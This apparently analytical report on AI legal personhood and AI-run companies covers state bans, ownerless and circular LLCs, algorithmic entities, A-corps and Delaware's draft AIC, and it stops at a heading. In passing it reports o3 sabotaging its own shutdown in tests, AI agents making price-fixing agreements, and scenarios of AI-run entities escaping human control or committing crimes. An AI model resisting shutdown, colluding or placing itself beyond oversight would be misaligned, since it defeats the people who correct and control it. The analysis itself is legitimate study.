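The sponsors of the first laws denying AI legal personhood were largely reacting to campaigns to give rivers and other natural objects legal rights. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment, and Utah's adds plants, weather and atmospheric gases, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law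 as a breach of the separation of powers.

AI Frontiers points out that the main effect of both laws is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future. Neither law determines who may run a company.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a legal entity, and any such appointment would be void. An AI system's owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and owners would have to maintain proper oversight of systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

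The Missouri House of Representatives' official summary of its bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contains nearly the same list. Both bills also cover veil piercing. In Missouri, a court could make a parent company pay for significant harm if, for example, it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to cover damages. In Ohio, a parent would have no liability under the veil-piercing doctrine for breaches of the bill unless the injured person proved one of an almost identical set of conditions. Similar wording could therefore favor victims in Missouri but parent companies in Ohio, though another clause in the Ohio bill says companies may not use their existing protections to evade responsibility for direct harm.

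Missouri's bill lapsed when the 2025 session ended, and AI Frontiers did not include Missouri among the four states it listed in September 2026 as having such laws. Ohio's bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. Its sponsor, the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, chairs that committee. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that he said after the November 2026 election that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote. Legislators had until mid-December to pass them, and a bill that hasn't passed by the end of the two-year session has to start again.

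These bills usually have enough votes to pass. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2, and Tennessee's passed 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The idea has support in both parties. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's legislature, was preparing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

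### Reasons for and against the bans

Supporters mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Evans's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that the bill would close a loophole for companies that blame harm on an "AI agent". Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, gave the example of a self-driving car company that blames a crash on its software. He thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

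Claggett also has a religious reason, his belief that only humans bear the image of God. Late-night television mocked his bill for banning marriage to chatbots, but he told WVXU that it was more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions (*AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills*, 2026).

A state can address the reasonable worry about blame without a law about personhood. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Air Canada lost a similar argument about its chatbot under ordinary law. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which calls the bans premature, says that existing law can hold several parties responsible for the same harm.

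TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposed the Ohio bill for different reasons. It told the committee that the definition of AI could cover any rules-based software. It also said that the liability provisions posed "an existential risk" to developers and that product liability law already dealt with defective designs. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, liked the bill but agreed that the definition was too broad, since it would cover spellcheckers. Claggett promised to narrow it. Scott disagreed with TechNet about product liability law, which he said generally doesn't apply to software because software isn't tangible. If he is right, the bill would fill a gap in the law, at considerable cost to software companies.

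Other critics object that the bans are permanent. The Regulatory Review complains that none of them has an expiry date or requires legislators to consider new scientific evidence. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. A ban that expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it would still stop companies from shifting blame in the meantime. AI Frontiers suggests that future AI agents with goals of their own might obey the law more reliably if they had property that a court could take away. This is speculative, as AI Frontiers accepts, but a legislature can repeal a ban if the idea proves correct.

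The ban on company offices needs its own defence, because neither California's rule nor product liability law determines who runs a company. The best defence is the boiler example, in which a human director, unlike the program, has a reason to pay for the inspections. But in a state that already requires human directors, the ban would mainly affect LLCs and partnerships, which could easily avoid it. Ana could remove the program's title, appoint herself manager and accept all its recommendations. The bill's duty of oversight might do more good, because it would apply to her whatever she called the program.

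Larch could also form its company outside Ohio. Ohio's ban covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", but US courts normally use the law of the state where a company was formed to decide who may direct it. If another state allowed AI managers, an Ohio judge would have to decide whether an AI could manage Larch's kiosks in Cleveland.

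## Companies with no human in control under existing law

As long as Ana is at the end of the chain, she can replace any manager below her, including a program. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that US law already lets a founder leave the chain, so that a program runs the company and nobody owns it. He first suggested this in 2014, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*.

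### What counts as an algorithmic entity

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) calls a legal entity an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes its decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program, but the definition requires that no human can still modify it.

None of the AI-run businesses described so far meets this test. Steve-001 works under an owner who sets its permissions, and Andon Labs replaced the model behind Mona when it wanted to. A company could leave 99% of its decisions to software and still have a human controller, as long as somebody could switch off or change the software.

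A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) usually fails the test too, because the people who hold its tokens make its decisions. A DAO keeps its rules and money in *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. The token holders vote on proposals, and the smart contracts carry out the result, for example by paying a supplier.

If a DAO doesn't register as a company, a court may treat its token holders as partners who are personally liable for its debts. In 2021 Wyoming passed a statute that lets a DAO register as an LLC. As enacted, it allowed founders to declare their DAO "algorithmically managed", but the smart contracts had to be upgradeable, so in practice somebody could still change the program. A DAO would also dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes,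 2021) reports that several states had recently changed their business law to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code.

### An LLC with no members

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out his original method in four steps. Suppose Ana wants a program to run a few coffee vending machines forever.

1. She forms an LLC, Larch Vending, and becomes its only member.
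2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the machines, the program's computer and the rights to the software to the company.
4. She withdraws as a member.

Larch Vending now has no owner, but it can still hold property, make contracts and go to court. The program's output counts as the company's decision. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* calls this indirect personhood. Unlike the program, Larch Vending can be a principal, so it can hire a human to refill the machines and sign for deliveries.

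LoPucki thinks even a simple program, on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, might run a vending business for years, until circumstances changed in a way it could not handle.

The second step relies on a principle that *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, calls algorithm-agreement equivalence. Under this principle, a company's constitution can adopt the output of a physical system as the company's own act. Businesses already do this on a small scale when software calculates the owners' pay by a formula that no human follows in detail. A court must be able to verify the output, so Ana's agreement should specify which computer's output counts and where the computer records its decisions.

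The fourth step is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern explains that under this act an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, unless its operating agreement says otherwise. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. On his reading, Ana could change "90 days" to "90 years" in her LLC's agreement, or remove the rule entirely.

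New York's statute gives the last member's legal representative 180 days, or whatever other period the operating agreement provides, to continue the company and bring in a new member. Delaware has a similar clause. This supports Bayern less than it seems to, because the period is meant for finding a successor, and an agreement that set it at a thousand years would defeat that purpose even though the wording allows it. Virginia's statute supports Bayern better, since it sets no default time limit.

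### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second method avoids the question of whether an LLC needs a member.

1. Ana forms two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. She gives each an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to the program.
3. She has A admit B as a member, and B admit A.
4. She withdraws from both.

Each company still has exactly one member, so the rule on memberless companies never applies. The method works because any legal person, including another LLC, can be a member of an LLC. It is harder with corporations because Delaware does not let a subsidiary vote its shares in its own parent, which directors could otherwise use to keep themselves in office. The typical LLC statute has no such rule, and A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements already specify who decides.

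No human then holds any of the four parts of control. The legal right to decide comes from the operating agreements, and the practical power belongs to the program. Only B could remove A's decision-maker, and B does what the program decides. If A pays out $100 in profits, the money goes to B, which can pay profits only to A. Money can leave the pair as wages, purchases or gifts, but not as a return to an investor.

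LoPucki, who regards such companies as a grave danger, calls Bayern's claim that an LLC can exist without members "questionable" under both the New York and the uniform statutes. But he agrees that two LLCs that own each other satisfy the requirement to have a member, and concludes that this method probably works in all or nearly all US states. If so, the dispute over memberless LLCs matters less, because a founder who worried about it could form a second company. Britain and Switzerland prohibit this kind of circular ownership.

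A founder can also come close to removing human control by giving the company human members who have no power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 members, but 20 have promised in advance to vote no. At most 980 can vote yes, so the program stays in charge. Four friends of the project could achieve the same result more cheaply by requiring unanimity and signing contracts not to interfere, but they could all agree to change their minds.

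### If the software fails

Suppose A owns 20 vending machines and its program stops working in March. The machines sell coffee until the beans run out. A still exists and still owes rent, but nobody can hire a programmer for it, because the operating agreement gives that decision to the program. B can help only if A's agreement lets B install a replacement program and B runs on separate software, because if one program ran both companies, B is also unable to act.

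In June the landlord sues. If nobody answers for A, the court can enter a default judgment, which means the landlord wins without a trial. This happened to a DAO in *CFTC v Ooki DAO* (2023). A US regulator delivered its lawsuit through the help-chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. The DAO did not appear in court, and the judge ordered it to pay $643,542.

Bayern suggests retaining a lawyer from the start, with power only to defend the company in lawsuits. The lawyer could contest the landlord's claim but could not restart the business. A careful founder would also let someone outside the company repair the program, but that person could then modify it, so the company would no longer be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense.

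The state might eventually dissolve A for unpaid fees. The company would then continue to exist during a period of *winding up*, which can take years, while someone sells its assets and pays its creditors. Bayern points out that a program could do this work too. If the program has failed, a court would probably appoint somebody to do it.

### Would a court accept the result?

Bayern's main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. By Bayern's account, one of Scherer's arguments is that a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons".

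Bayern replies that the same sentence makes an exception where the context requires one, and that another section of the statute plainly allows for periods without members. Virginia and the uniform act also let people form "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until someone needs a company. This shows that an LLC can exist without members. It is weaker evidence that one can do so forever, because a shelf company is meant to gain a member eventually and Larch Vending is not.

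German lawyers have argued about the same question since 1915. A German limited company can lose its only member by accident, for example if the owner leaves her shares to the company in her will. Most German scholars think a company with no members can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, partly because nobody remains to make its decisions. Bayern, Burri and colleagues note that this reason is much weaker if software can make the decisions.

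Scherer's broader objection is that a company without humans would be absurd, and that courts would find some way to refuse it. Bayern answers with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC, and they sue. It is unclear how the neighbours have been wronged, and it would be unfair to return the house to the seller, who has already been paid.

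In the example, a court would be unlikely to undo the sale. It could instead leave the sale alone, declare the LLC dissolved and have someone sell the house and pay the debts. The remaining money would have no obvious owner, which is awkward but hardly a reason to let the company continue. The challenge might also come from someone more sympathetic than the neighbours, such as an unpaid builder or a tax office.

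Another objection is that law exists for human purposes. Bayern replies that a company can serve people even if it has no human members. His example is a fund whose software awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check. He adds that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company, and that lawyers once found the one-person company strange too.

These are good answers to the charge of absurdity, though weaker answers to the worry behind the boiler example, that a company will behave worse if no human has anything to lose. But Bayern is describing what the statutes permit rather than defending it, and he accepts that legislatures could change them.

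He argues that a founder needs only one state to accept the arrangement, since courts elsewhere would normally follow that state's law on who may run the company. If Virginia's courts accepted Larch Vending, it could probably put its machines in Ohio as well.

### LoPucki's argument that states could not stop them

LoPucki is more pessimistic, arguing from four premises that current law gives governments no effective way to prevent or control algorithmic entities.

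*Software can control most kinds of company.* LoPucki tested this on the Delaware corporation, which normally needs human directors. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that had an LLC manage it instead of a board. Delaware granted the charter and later accepted an online annual report that named no director. In August 2017, the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing. However, the filing office accepted the forms without ruling that the arrangement was lawful, and no creditor or shareholder was there to challenge it.

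Where the law requires human directors, a program could hire *nominee directors*, people who lend their names to companies for a fee, as some residents of Sark did. LoPucki says the practice is common and cites records showing that two people each held more than 4,000 directorships.

*Companies can move between legal systems.* A company can merge into a foreign one, convert into one, or sell its assets to one and dissolve. LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six offered at least one way in and one way out, while China and Japan offered neither. If Virginia banned ownerless companies, Larch Vending could become a Cayman Islands company and leave its machines where they are.

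LoPucki acknowledges that this premise has an important limit, because a government can seize whatever remains on its territory. Vending machines are easy to find, so moving would protect a business that sold coffee from them much less than one that consisted of software and cryptocurrency.

*Governments cannot tell who controls a company.* LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents at all.

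In 2017 Congress was considering a bill that would make US companies disclose their human owners, and LoPucki thought it was unlikely to pass. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 introduced such a requirement, which suggested that he had been too pessimistic, but the 2025 exemption for domestic companies made the American part of his premise largely true again.

*States compete to sell company charters.* In 2004, fees and taxes from companies made up 27% of Delaware's budget. LoPucki expects that founders would go to another state if one added restrictions, and that legislatures will therefore avoid adding them.

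This is the least certain premise. The four states that have ruled out AI personhood evidently did not fear losing much business, although none of those laws determines who may run a company. Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies keeps a member above the AI agent. Legislatures may also act quickly after a scandal. Still, a ban in 49 states would do little if the fiftieth welcomed the business.

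### Why crime might come first

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime because their advantage over companies with human controllers is greatest there. A court cannot imprison a program, and a program has no friends or relatives whose disapproval might restrain it. It will also have no sympathy for its victims unless somebody has built that in. Some of the models in Andon Labs' simulations did fix prices for profit, but fixing the price of a soft drink is far less serious than brokering assassinations, as LoPucki imagines an algorithmic entity doing.

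A program can commit some crimes without a company, such as encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. But it could not easily spend the money, because leasing an office or opening a bank account requires an identity. If it posed as a human, somebody might uncover the fraud. A company would give it a genuine legal identity, and customers are used to dealing with companies through a changing series of employees.

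The ability to copy itself also helps a program survive bans. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program that formed a company in all ten could expect one to survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be about 65%. The chance would probably be lower in practice, because one notorious crime could prompt all ten bans.

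LoPucki also considers why anyone would start such a company and then give up control of it. A terrorist might want destruction rather than profit, and a hobbyist might be curious. Others might hope to escape blame for what the program did later.

Bayern had already argued that removing the humans adds little, because a program with one willing human collaborator can do nearly everything an ownerless company could, and most AI systems already belong to companies whose managers can give them as much freedom as they like. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator can lose her nerve, feel pity or go to prison, and that nobody can quickly copy her.

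Both are partly right. Most criminals want the proceeds, so an ordinary fraudster has little reason to abandon a profitable company to its software. If he arranges for the program to send him the money, investigators can follow the payments to him. LoPucki's argument works better for founders who want something other than money. Even in those cases, the police can act without deterring the program itself, by freezing its accounts or threatening the people who host its servers and refill its machines.

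### Banks, registered agents and tax forms

A company that needs no human owner may still need human names on its paperwork.

Every Delaware company must have a registered agent or office in the state to receive legal documents. This service is easy to buy, since commercial agents each act for thousands of companies. The company must also give the agent the name, address and telephone number of a human contact. The contact may be a hired lawyer or nominee who forwards messages to an e-mail address without knowing that a program reads them.

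Tax rules are harder to satisfy without a human. A US company applying for a federal tax number must name a "responsible party", who has to be a human unless the applicant is a government body. There is also a problem if two LLCs are each other's only owner. US tax rules by default treat an LLC with one owner as part of that owner, so each LLC would be part of the other. The companies could avoid this by choosing to be taxed as corporations, but someone with authority would have to sign the form.

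Banks are probably the biggest obstacle, because they normally want the name of a human who controls the company. Ana could open the account before she withdrew, but the bank's records would then be wrong, and the bank might freeze the account when it found out.

Banks' identity checks have failed before. J. C. Sharman, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 3,773 firms, had earlier bought a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders. He then opened an online account for it at one of the five largest US banks, using a scan of his driving licence that showed an old address. LoPucki takes this as evidence that algorithmic entities would have little difficulty opening accounts. But Sharman gave the bank his real name, whereas a program would have had to borrow a human's name or forge the licence. He also opened the account before US banks had to ask who controls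 a company.

A company could use cryptocurrency instead of a bank, and Bayern's first examples relied on it. This suits a company that rents out computer storage and pays its suppliers online, but Larch Vending would still have to find a landlord, a coffee wholesaler and an insurer willing to take cryptocurrency.

A human nominee could solve most of these problems. LoPucki still counts a company as algorithmic if its human representatives have neither the right nor the ability to control it. But the nominee could ignore the program's instructions, keep the money or call the police, and might be strongly tempted to because there would be no human owner to notice.

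BA 230 Corporation is the closest thing to a working example in Bayern's and LoPucki's accounts, but it is not an algorithmic entity because no program ran it. LoPucki created it himself as a test, and it shows that Delaware will register a corporation with no board. A real algorithmic entity could be hard to recognise because an LLC's operating agreement is normally private, and a customer who bought a coffee from Larch Vending would have no reason to ask who owned the machine.

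## New company forms designed to be run by AI

The ownerless companies that Bayern and LoPucki describe depend on statutes written without AI in mind. In 2026, a group of three scholars, officials in Delaware and the government of Argentina each proposed a company form designed for AI. The scholars' A-corp would have human owners, and Argentina's automated company would have a human administrator. Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would have a single owner, which could be another company.

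### The A-corp and the problem of counting AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets Claude fix a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap Qwen agents to look at nearby routers. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and an unknown agent calling itself a version of Claude approved the connection to the contractor's network. Nobody can say which AI was responsible or how many were involved.

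*Thin identity* means tying each AI act to a human, much as a bank's identity checks tie a payment to a customer. Without it, the contractor in the story cannot tell whether to blame the user, a network service or a stranger who set a trap.

*Thick identity* means sorting AI systems into separate agents, each with lasting and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this because owners cannot foresee or watch everything an AI agent does. They compare such an agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. If only Walmart were liable, the employee would face no penalty despite being best able to prevent the killings. Likewise, because punishing Claude does not deter Qwen, a penalty could influence a misbehaving AI agent only if it fell on that agent.

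AI systems are harder to count than humans, who each have one body. A single conversation with an AI system may run on chips in several data centres, and anyone with access can copy the system or replace its parts one at a time. Copies may also have different goals. If one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, they might cooperate, or they might compete for the same travel budget.

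Experiments give only hints about what an AI system treats as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. This may mean that some models extend their concern to copies, but small wording changes can also affect a model for other reasons.

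The A-corp would be a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. To solve the thin problem, its founders would have to disclose the owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record. To solve the thick problem, the law would treat the A-corp as the unit instead of counting the agents, and would rely on the agents inside to organise themselves.

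### Keys, tokens and a registry

1. The owner registers the A-corp and gives an AI manager its private key, a secret code that lets the holder sign digital messages that nobody else could have signed.
2. The manager issues *tokens*, which carry narrower permissions, to other agents.
3. An agent presents its token to a bank or supplier, which checks the signature and the limits against a public registry.
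4. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the key, and from the key to the company and its owner.

At Larch, the buying agent's token might cover orders of up to $500 from two suppliers until the end of December. The supplier's computer would reject an order for $5,000, just as a bank declines a card payment above the card's limit. In Ana's chain, only instructions between programs connected the AI manager to its workers. Tokens would strengthen that link, because the manager could revoke them and outsiders could check them. The seller of scrap railcars could have checked a token instead of trusting an e-mail address.

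The manager could also give a token to another A-corp, so a chain of control might run through several companies with different owners. Any act an AI took under a company's credentials would be that company's act, and the company could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority.

A valid signature proves which company acted, but not that the decision was sensible. The Wall Street Journal's staff got past Seymour Cash with forged board papers. If an A-corp's manager believed similar papers, it could sign away the stock with a genuine key, and the company would be bound.

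Owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would give people a reason to register, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they commit fraud, leave a company without enough money or order wrongdoing themselves. They would accept stricter rules if these prove necessary in practice.

They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle never chose to deal with the AI, and a buyer of illegal goods would prefer not to know who the seller is. They think the law should eventually require AI agents to use an A-corp for significant public dealings, and penalise businesses that fail to check that they do. They think this requirement would also address LoPucki's worry that algorithmic entities would move to lenient countries, because the United States could deny unregistered agents access to its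 markets and computing power.

### Would the agents organise themselves?

The case for self-organisation is that an AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal. If it can hold them only through an A-corp, it has a reason to protect the company's money. The agent with the key will share wide powers only with agents that have the same goals. It will test other agents on small jobs, so the copy of Claude that prefers Copenhagen might get permission only to book a car to the airport. It will also avoid breaking the law, because damages would use up money it needs.

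Managers will sometimes misjudge other agents. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to eliminate any A-corp whose agents work against each other as a result, because it will run out of money and close. They expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals, and no one would have to look inside the companies to bring this about.

Arbel and colleagues draw this argument from economic theory and do not report an experiment that tests it. Some AI agents have used their authority carelessly even though they had a business to protect. Claudius believed an unverified claim about who its boss was, Seymour granted most requests for leniency, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rules about contracts as soon as it had written them. Better models may be more careful, so these cases are a stronger reason not to rely on the incentives now than to reject the theory.

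Competition has a different weakness. It rewards companies for making money whether or not they obey the law. Claude Opus 5 finished a close second in one of Andon Labs' vending-machine contests even though it repeatedly made and broke price-fixing agreements. Competition would eliminate such a company only if somebody caught it and fined it heavily. Every A-corp that failed would also leave its creditors unpaid.

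An agent may have no incentive to protect the company's future. Two of the three best runs in CEO-Bench ended with no customers, which didn't hurt their scores because only the cash on the last day counted. An agent whose task ends months before a court takes the company's assets has little reason to avoid that loss.

The human owner complicates the argument further, because she can take the company's money as dividends. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, a fine might mostly take money that the AI could never have used. The fine would still give the owner a reason to choose her AI manager carefully, but the law needs only thin identity for that.

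AI Frontiers argues that lawmakers should keep the question open and that much more work is needed to learn whether legal incentives would influence an AI system. It notes that evidence may come soon, because the state bans on AI personhood do not stop anyone from having an AI run a corporation. Researchers could also test this at lower cost in a simulation, by giving AI managers the same shop under fines of different sizes and checking whether larger fines led to fewer violations and narrower tokens. If the size of the fine made no difference, an A-corp would give plaintiffs an entity to sue, but courts would have little influence over the AI.

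### Registering the agent, or adding a holding company

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering AI agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections that encourage people to sign up. Full registration also requires a *surety bond*, a third party's promise to pay if the agent's side does not, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and computers can read.

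Suppose Larch's buying agent had a $20,000 bond when it ordered 1,000 kilos of beans instead of 100. The supplier could claim on the bond without having to pierce two corporate veils to reach Ana. An A-corp's credentials would let the supplier identify a company, but that company might have no assets.

Werbach expects registration to support an insurance market that would keep the system going without government mandates. That could work for suppliers, who can refuse to deal with an uninsured agent. It would do less for the pedestrian, and on this point Arbel and colleagues have the better argument. Werbach would also build the registry on a blockchain, while they think ordinary software is enough. A later article in AI Frontiers, informed by a workshop in August 2026, also recommends IDs and registration for agents, along with "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave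 after release.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a two-tier structure that uses existing company law. An AI runs an operating company with a narrow stated purpose, and humans control the holding company above it. This is Ana's chain with an AI in charge of Larch Coffee. The humans can change or close the operating company through their votes, and nobody has to decide whether the AI is conscious. Brensing says a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

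Brensing relies on the holding company for "ultimate human liability", but ordinary company law would not provide it. As a shareholder of Larch Coffee, Larch Holdings would normally lose only its stake unless it guaranteed Larch Coffee's debts. Brensing also describes a similar design by Okuno and Okuno that uses a *series LLC*, a company divided into compartments with separate assets and debts. Each use of an AI model would have its own compartment. This would protect the owner well, but anyone who dealt with a compartment that had no money would bear the loss.

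### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's proposal, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026 with no named sponsor. According to a news account quoted by Jenkins (2026), who writes about company law, legislators were expected to introduce it in 2027.

An AIC would have one owner, called its *member*, who would choose an AI agent to be the company's manager. The draft bill makes the AI a legal agent of the company and counts it as a "person" wherever the bill refers to the manager. For these companies, that would reverse the rule DeMott described, under which a program cannot be a legal agent. The AI would still own nothing, because the money would belong to the AIC.

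The certificate that creates the company must name the member, although an LLC's certificate need not. It must also state the company's purpose in reasonable detail. This is the main limit on the AI, because the AIC has power to act only within its stated purpose. But the draft does not require anyone to build the limit into the software, as an A-corp's tokens would. If Larch Beans AIC exists to sell coffee beans wholesale and its AI buys cocoa futures, the member may find out only after the AI has spent the money.

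The member can retrain the AI and dissolve the company. If the company is left without an AI manager, the member must run it and appoint a new one within 30 days. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, the AIC dissolves unless someone eligible takes over. Ana therefore could not create an ownerless AIC simply by withdrawing, as she might with an LLC.

Under the draft, courts would also presume that the AI and the company know any fact that the AI holds or could derive from its abilities and training, and that the AI intended whatever consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. Claudius and Seymour did not notice the 1958 ban when they planned an illegal contract to buy onions. An AIC in their position would probably count as knowing about the ban if the model could have recalled the law when asked.

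This is stricter than the treatment of a human director, since nobody presumes that she remembers everything she has read. The presumption would help victims, who cannot cross-examine software about what it detected. But a model trained on much of the internet can "derive" a great many facts, and the draft does not explain what evidence would rebut the presumption.

AICs would exist only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state suspends some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would also sit on it. The committee would normally decide within 30 days but could extend that once by another 30. It could suspend only the rules an applicant had listed, and only if the agency responsible for them agreed. Criminal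 and consumer-protection law would still apply.

Each test could last up to 24 months and the sandbox 30 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment. Creditors of a dissolved AIC may have up to three years to sue, so some claims could outlast the act. The draft has no clause on how courts should handle those claims.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the test ends and where to complain. It would also have to say that Delaware does not endorse the business.

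The definitions make the trial narrower than its backers suggest. Only an entity formed in Delaware can enter the sandbox, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes humans, so Ana would have to own her AIC through a company. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) nevertheless describes the member as "a person or an entity".

An AIC may test its business only with counterparties that meet the same definition. Read literally, this would let Larch Beans AIC sell a sack of beans to a café company but not a latte to a passer-by. The restriction may be a mistake, because the draft also provides for complaints about consumer protection. If it is deliberate, it keeps the public out of the experiment, and Delaware would learn nothing about how AICs treat ordinary customers.

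### What the member would have to pay

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". It needs enough money for its business and must be able to pay its debts on time. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum sum, which the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that sum in cash or something close to cash.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000. Larch Beans AIC has $150,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash, and owes $40,000. It passes because its assets exceed the $90,000 total of its debts and the minimum, and its cash exceeds the minimum. If the AI spends $20,000 of the cash on beans, the company's total assets stay the same but its cash falls to $40,000. The member must then put in another $10,000.

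This duty to top up the company could defeat limited liability. Suppose that, before the AI buys those beans, a court orders the AIC to pay $500,000 for a contaminated shipment. Its liabilities rise to $540,000, so its assets would have to exceed $590,000. The member would have to contribute more than $440,000, and because the draft lets creditors enforce that duty, the creditor could collect the whole award.

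But another clause says that a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which clause prevails. Jenkins reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection its supporters intend. Her doubt is reasonable given this text. Even if the creditor won, the member might be a company with little money of its own.

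The draft also protects the member from claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, as long as the AIC had enough capital when the harm occurred. The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which includes a violation it should have known about. It is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. A member that ignored weekly reports of cocoa trading would probably be liable, so this rule gives owners a reason to watch the AI.

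The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name. If Larch Holdings made the AIC sell it beans at half price, Larch Holdings would have to sue itself. A receiver might be able to bring the claim after the AIC dissolved, but by then the money could be gone. The draft places no duty of loyalty or care on the AI manager, which only has to follow the operating agreement and the act.

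### Whether one AIC could own another

Under the draft, "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC." However, an ordinary Delaware LLC can be a member, and the draft does not bar an AIC from owning an LLC if that fits the AIC's stated purpose. Larch Beans AIC could therefore own Bridge LLC, which could own Roastery AIC.

The AI running Larch Beans AIC would then control Bridge LLC. Through Bridge, it could retrain or replace the AI that runs Roastery AIC, or close Roastery AIC. A court would enforce its power to replace that AI as it enforces Larch Holdings' votes in Larch Coffee. Ana could still intervene as long as she controlled the company that owned Larch Beans AIC.

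The wording also allows a version of Bayern's circle. Suppose Ana owns Bridge LLC, which is the only member of Larch Beans AIC, and she transfers Bridge to Larch Beans. The two companies then own each other, and neither has a human owner. Bridge can replace Larch Beans's AI manager, but that manager decides what Bridge does. The draft requires Bridge, as the member, to have a human representative, but Bridge chooses that person, so in practice the AI would make the choice.

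The sandbox committee could refuse to admit a company with such a structure, and officials could shut it down as contrary to public policy, but they would have to notice it first. The draft requires a filing when an AIC gets a new member, but not when that member gets a new owner. Legislators could solve both problems by excluding any member that an AIC owns or controls, directly or indirectly. An A-corp registry that recorded the humans at the end of the chain would also expose the circular ownership.

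### Argentina's automated company

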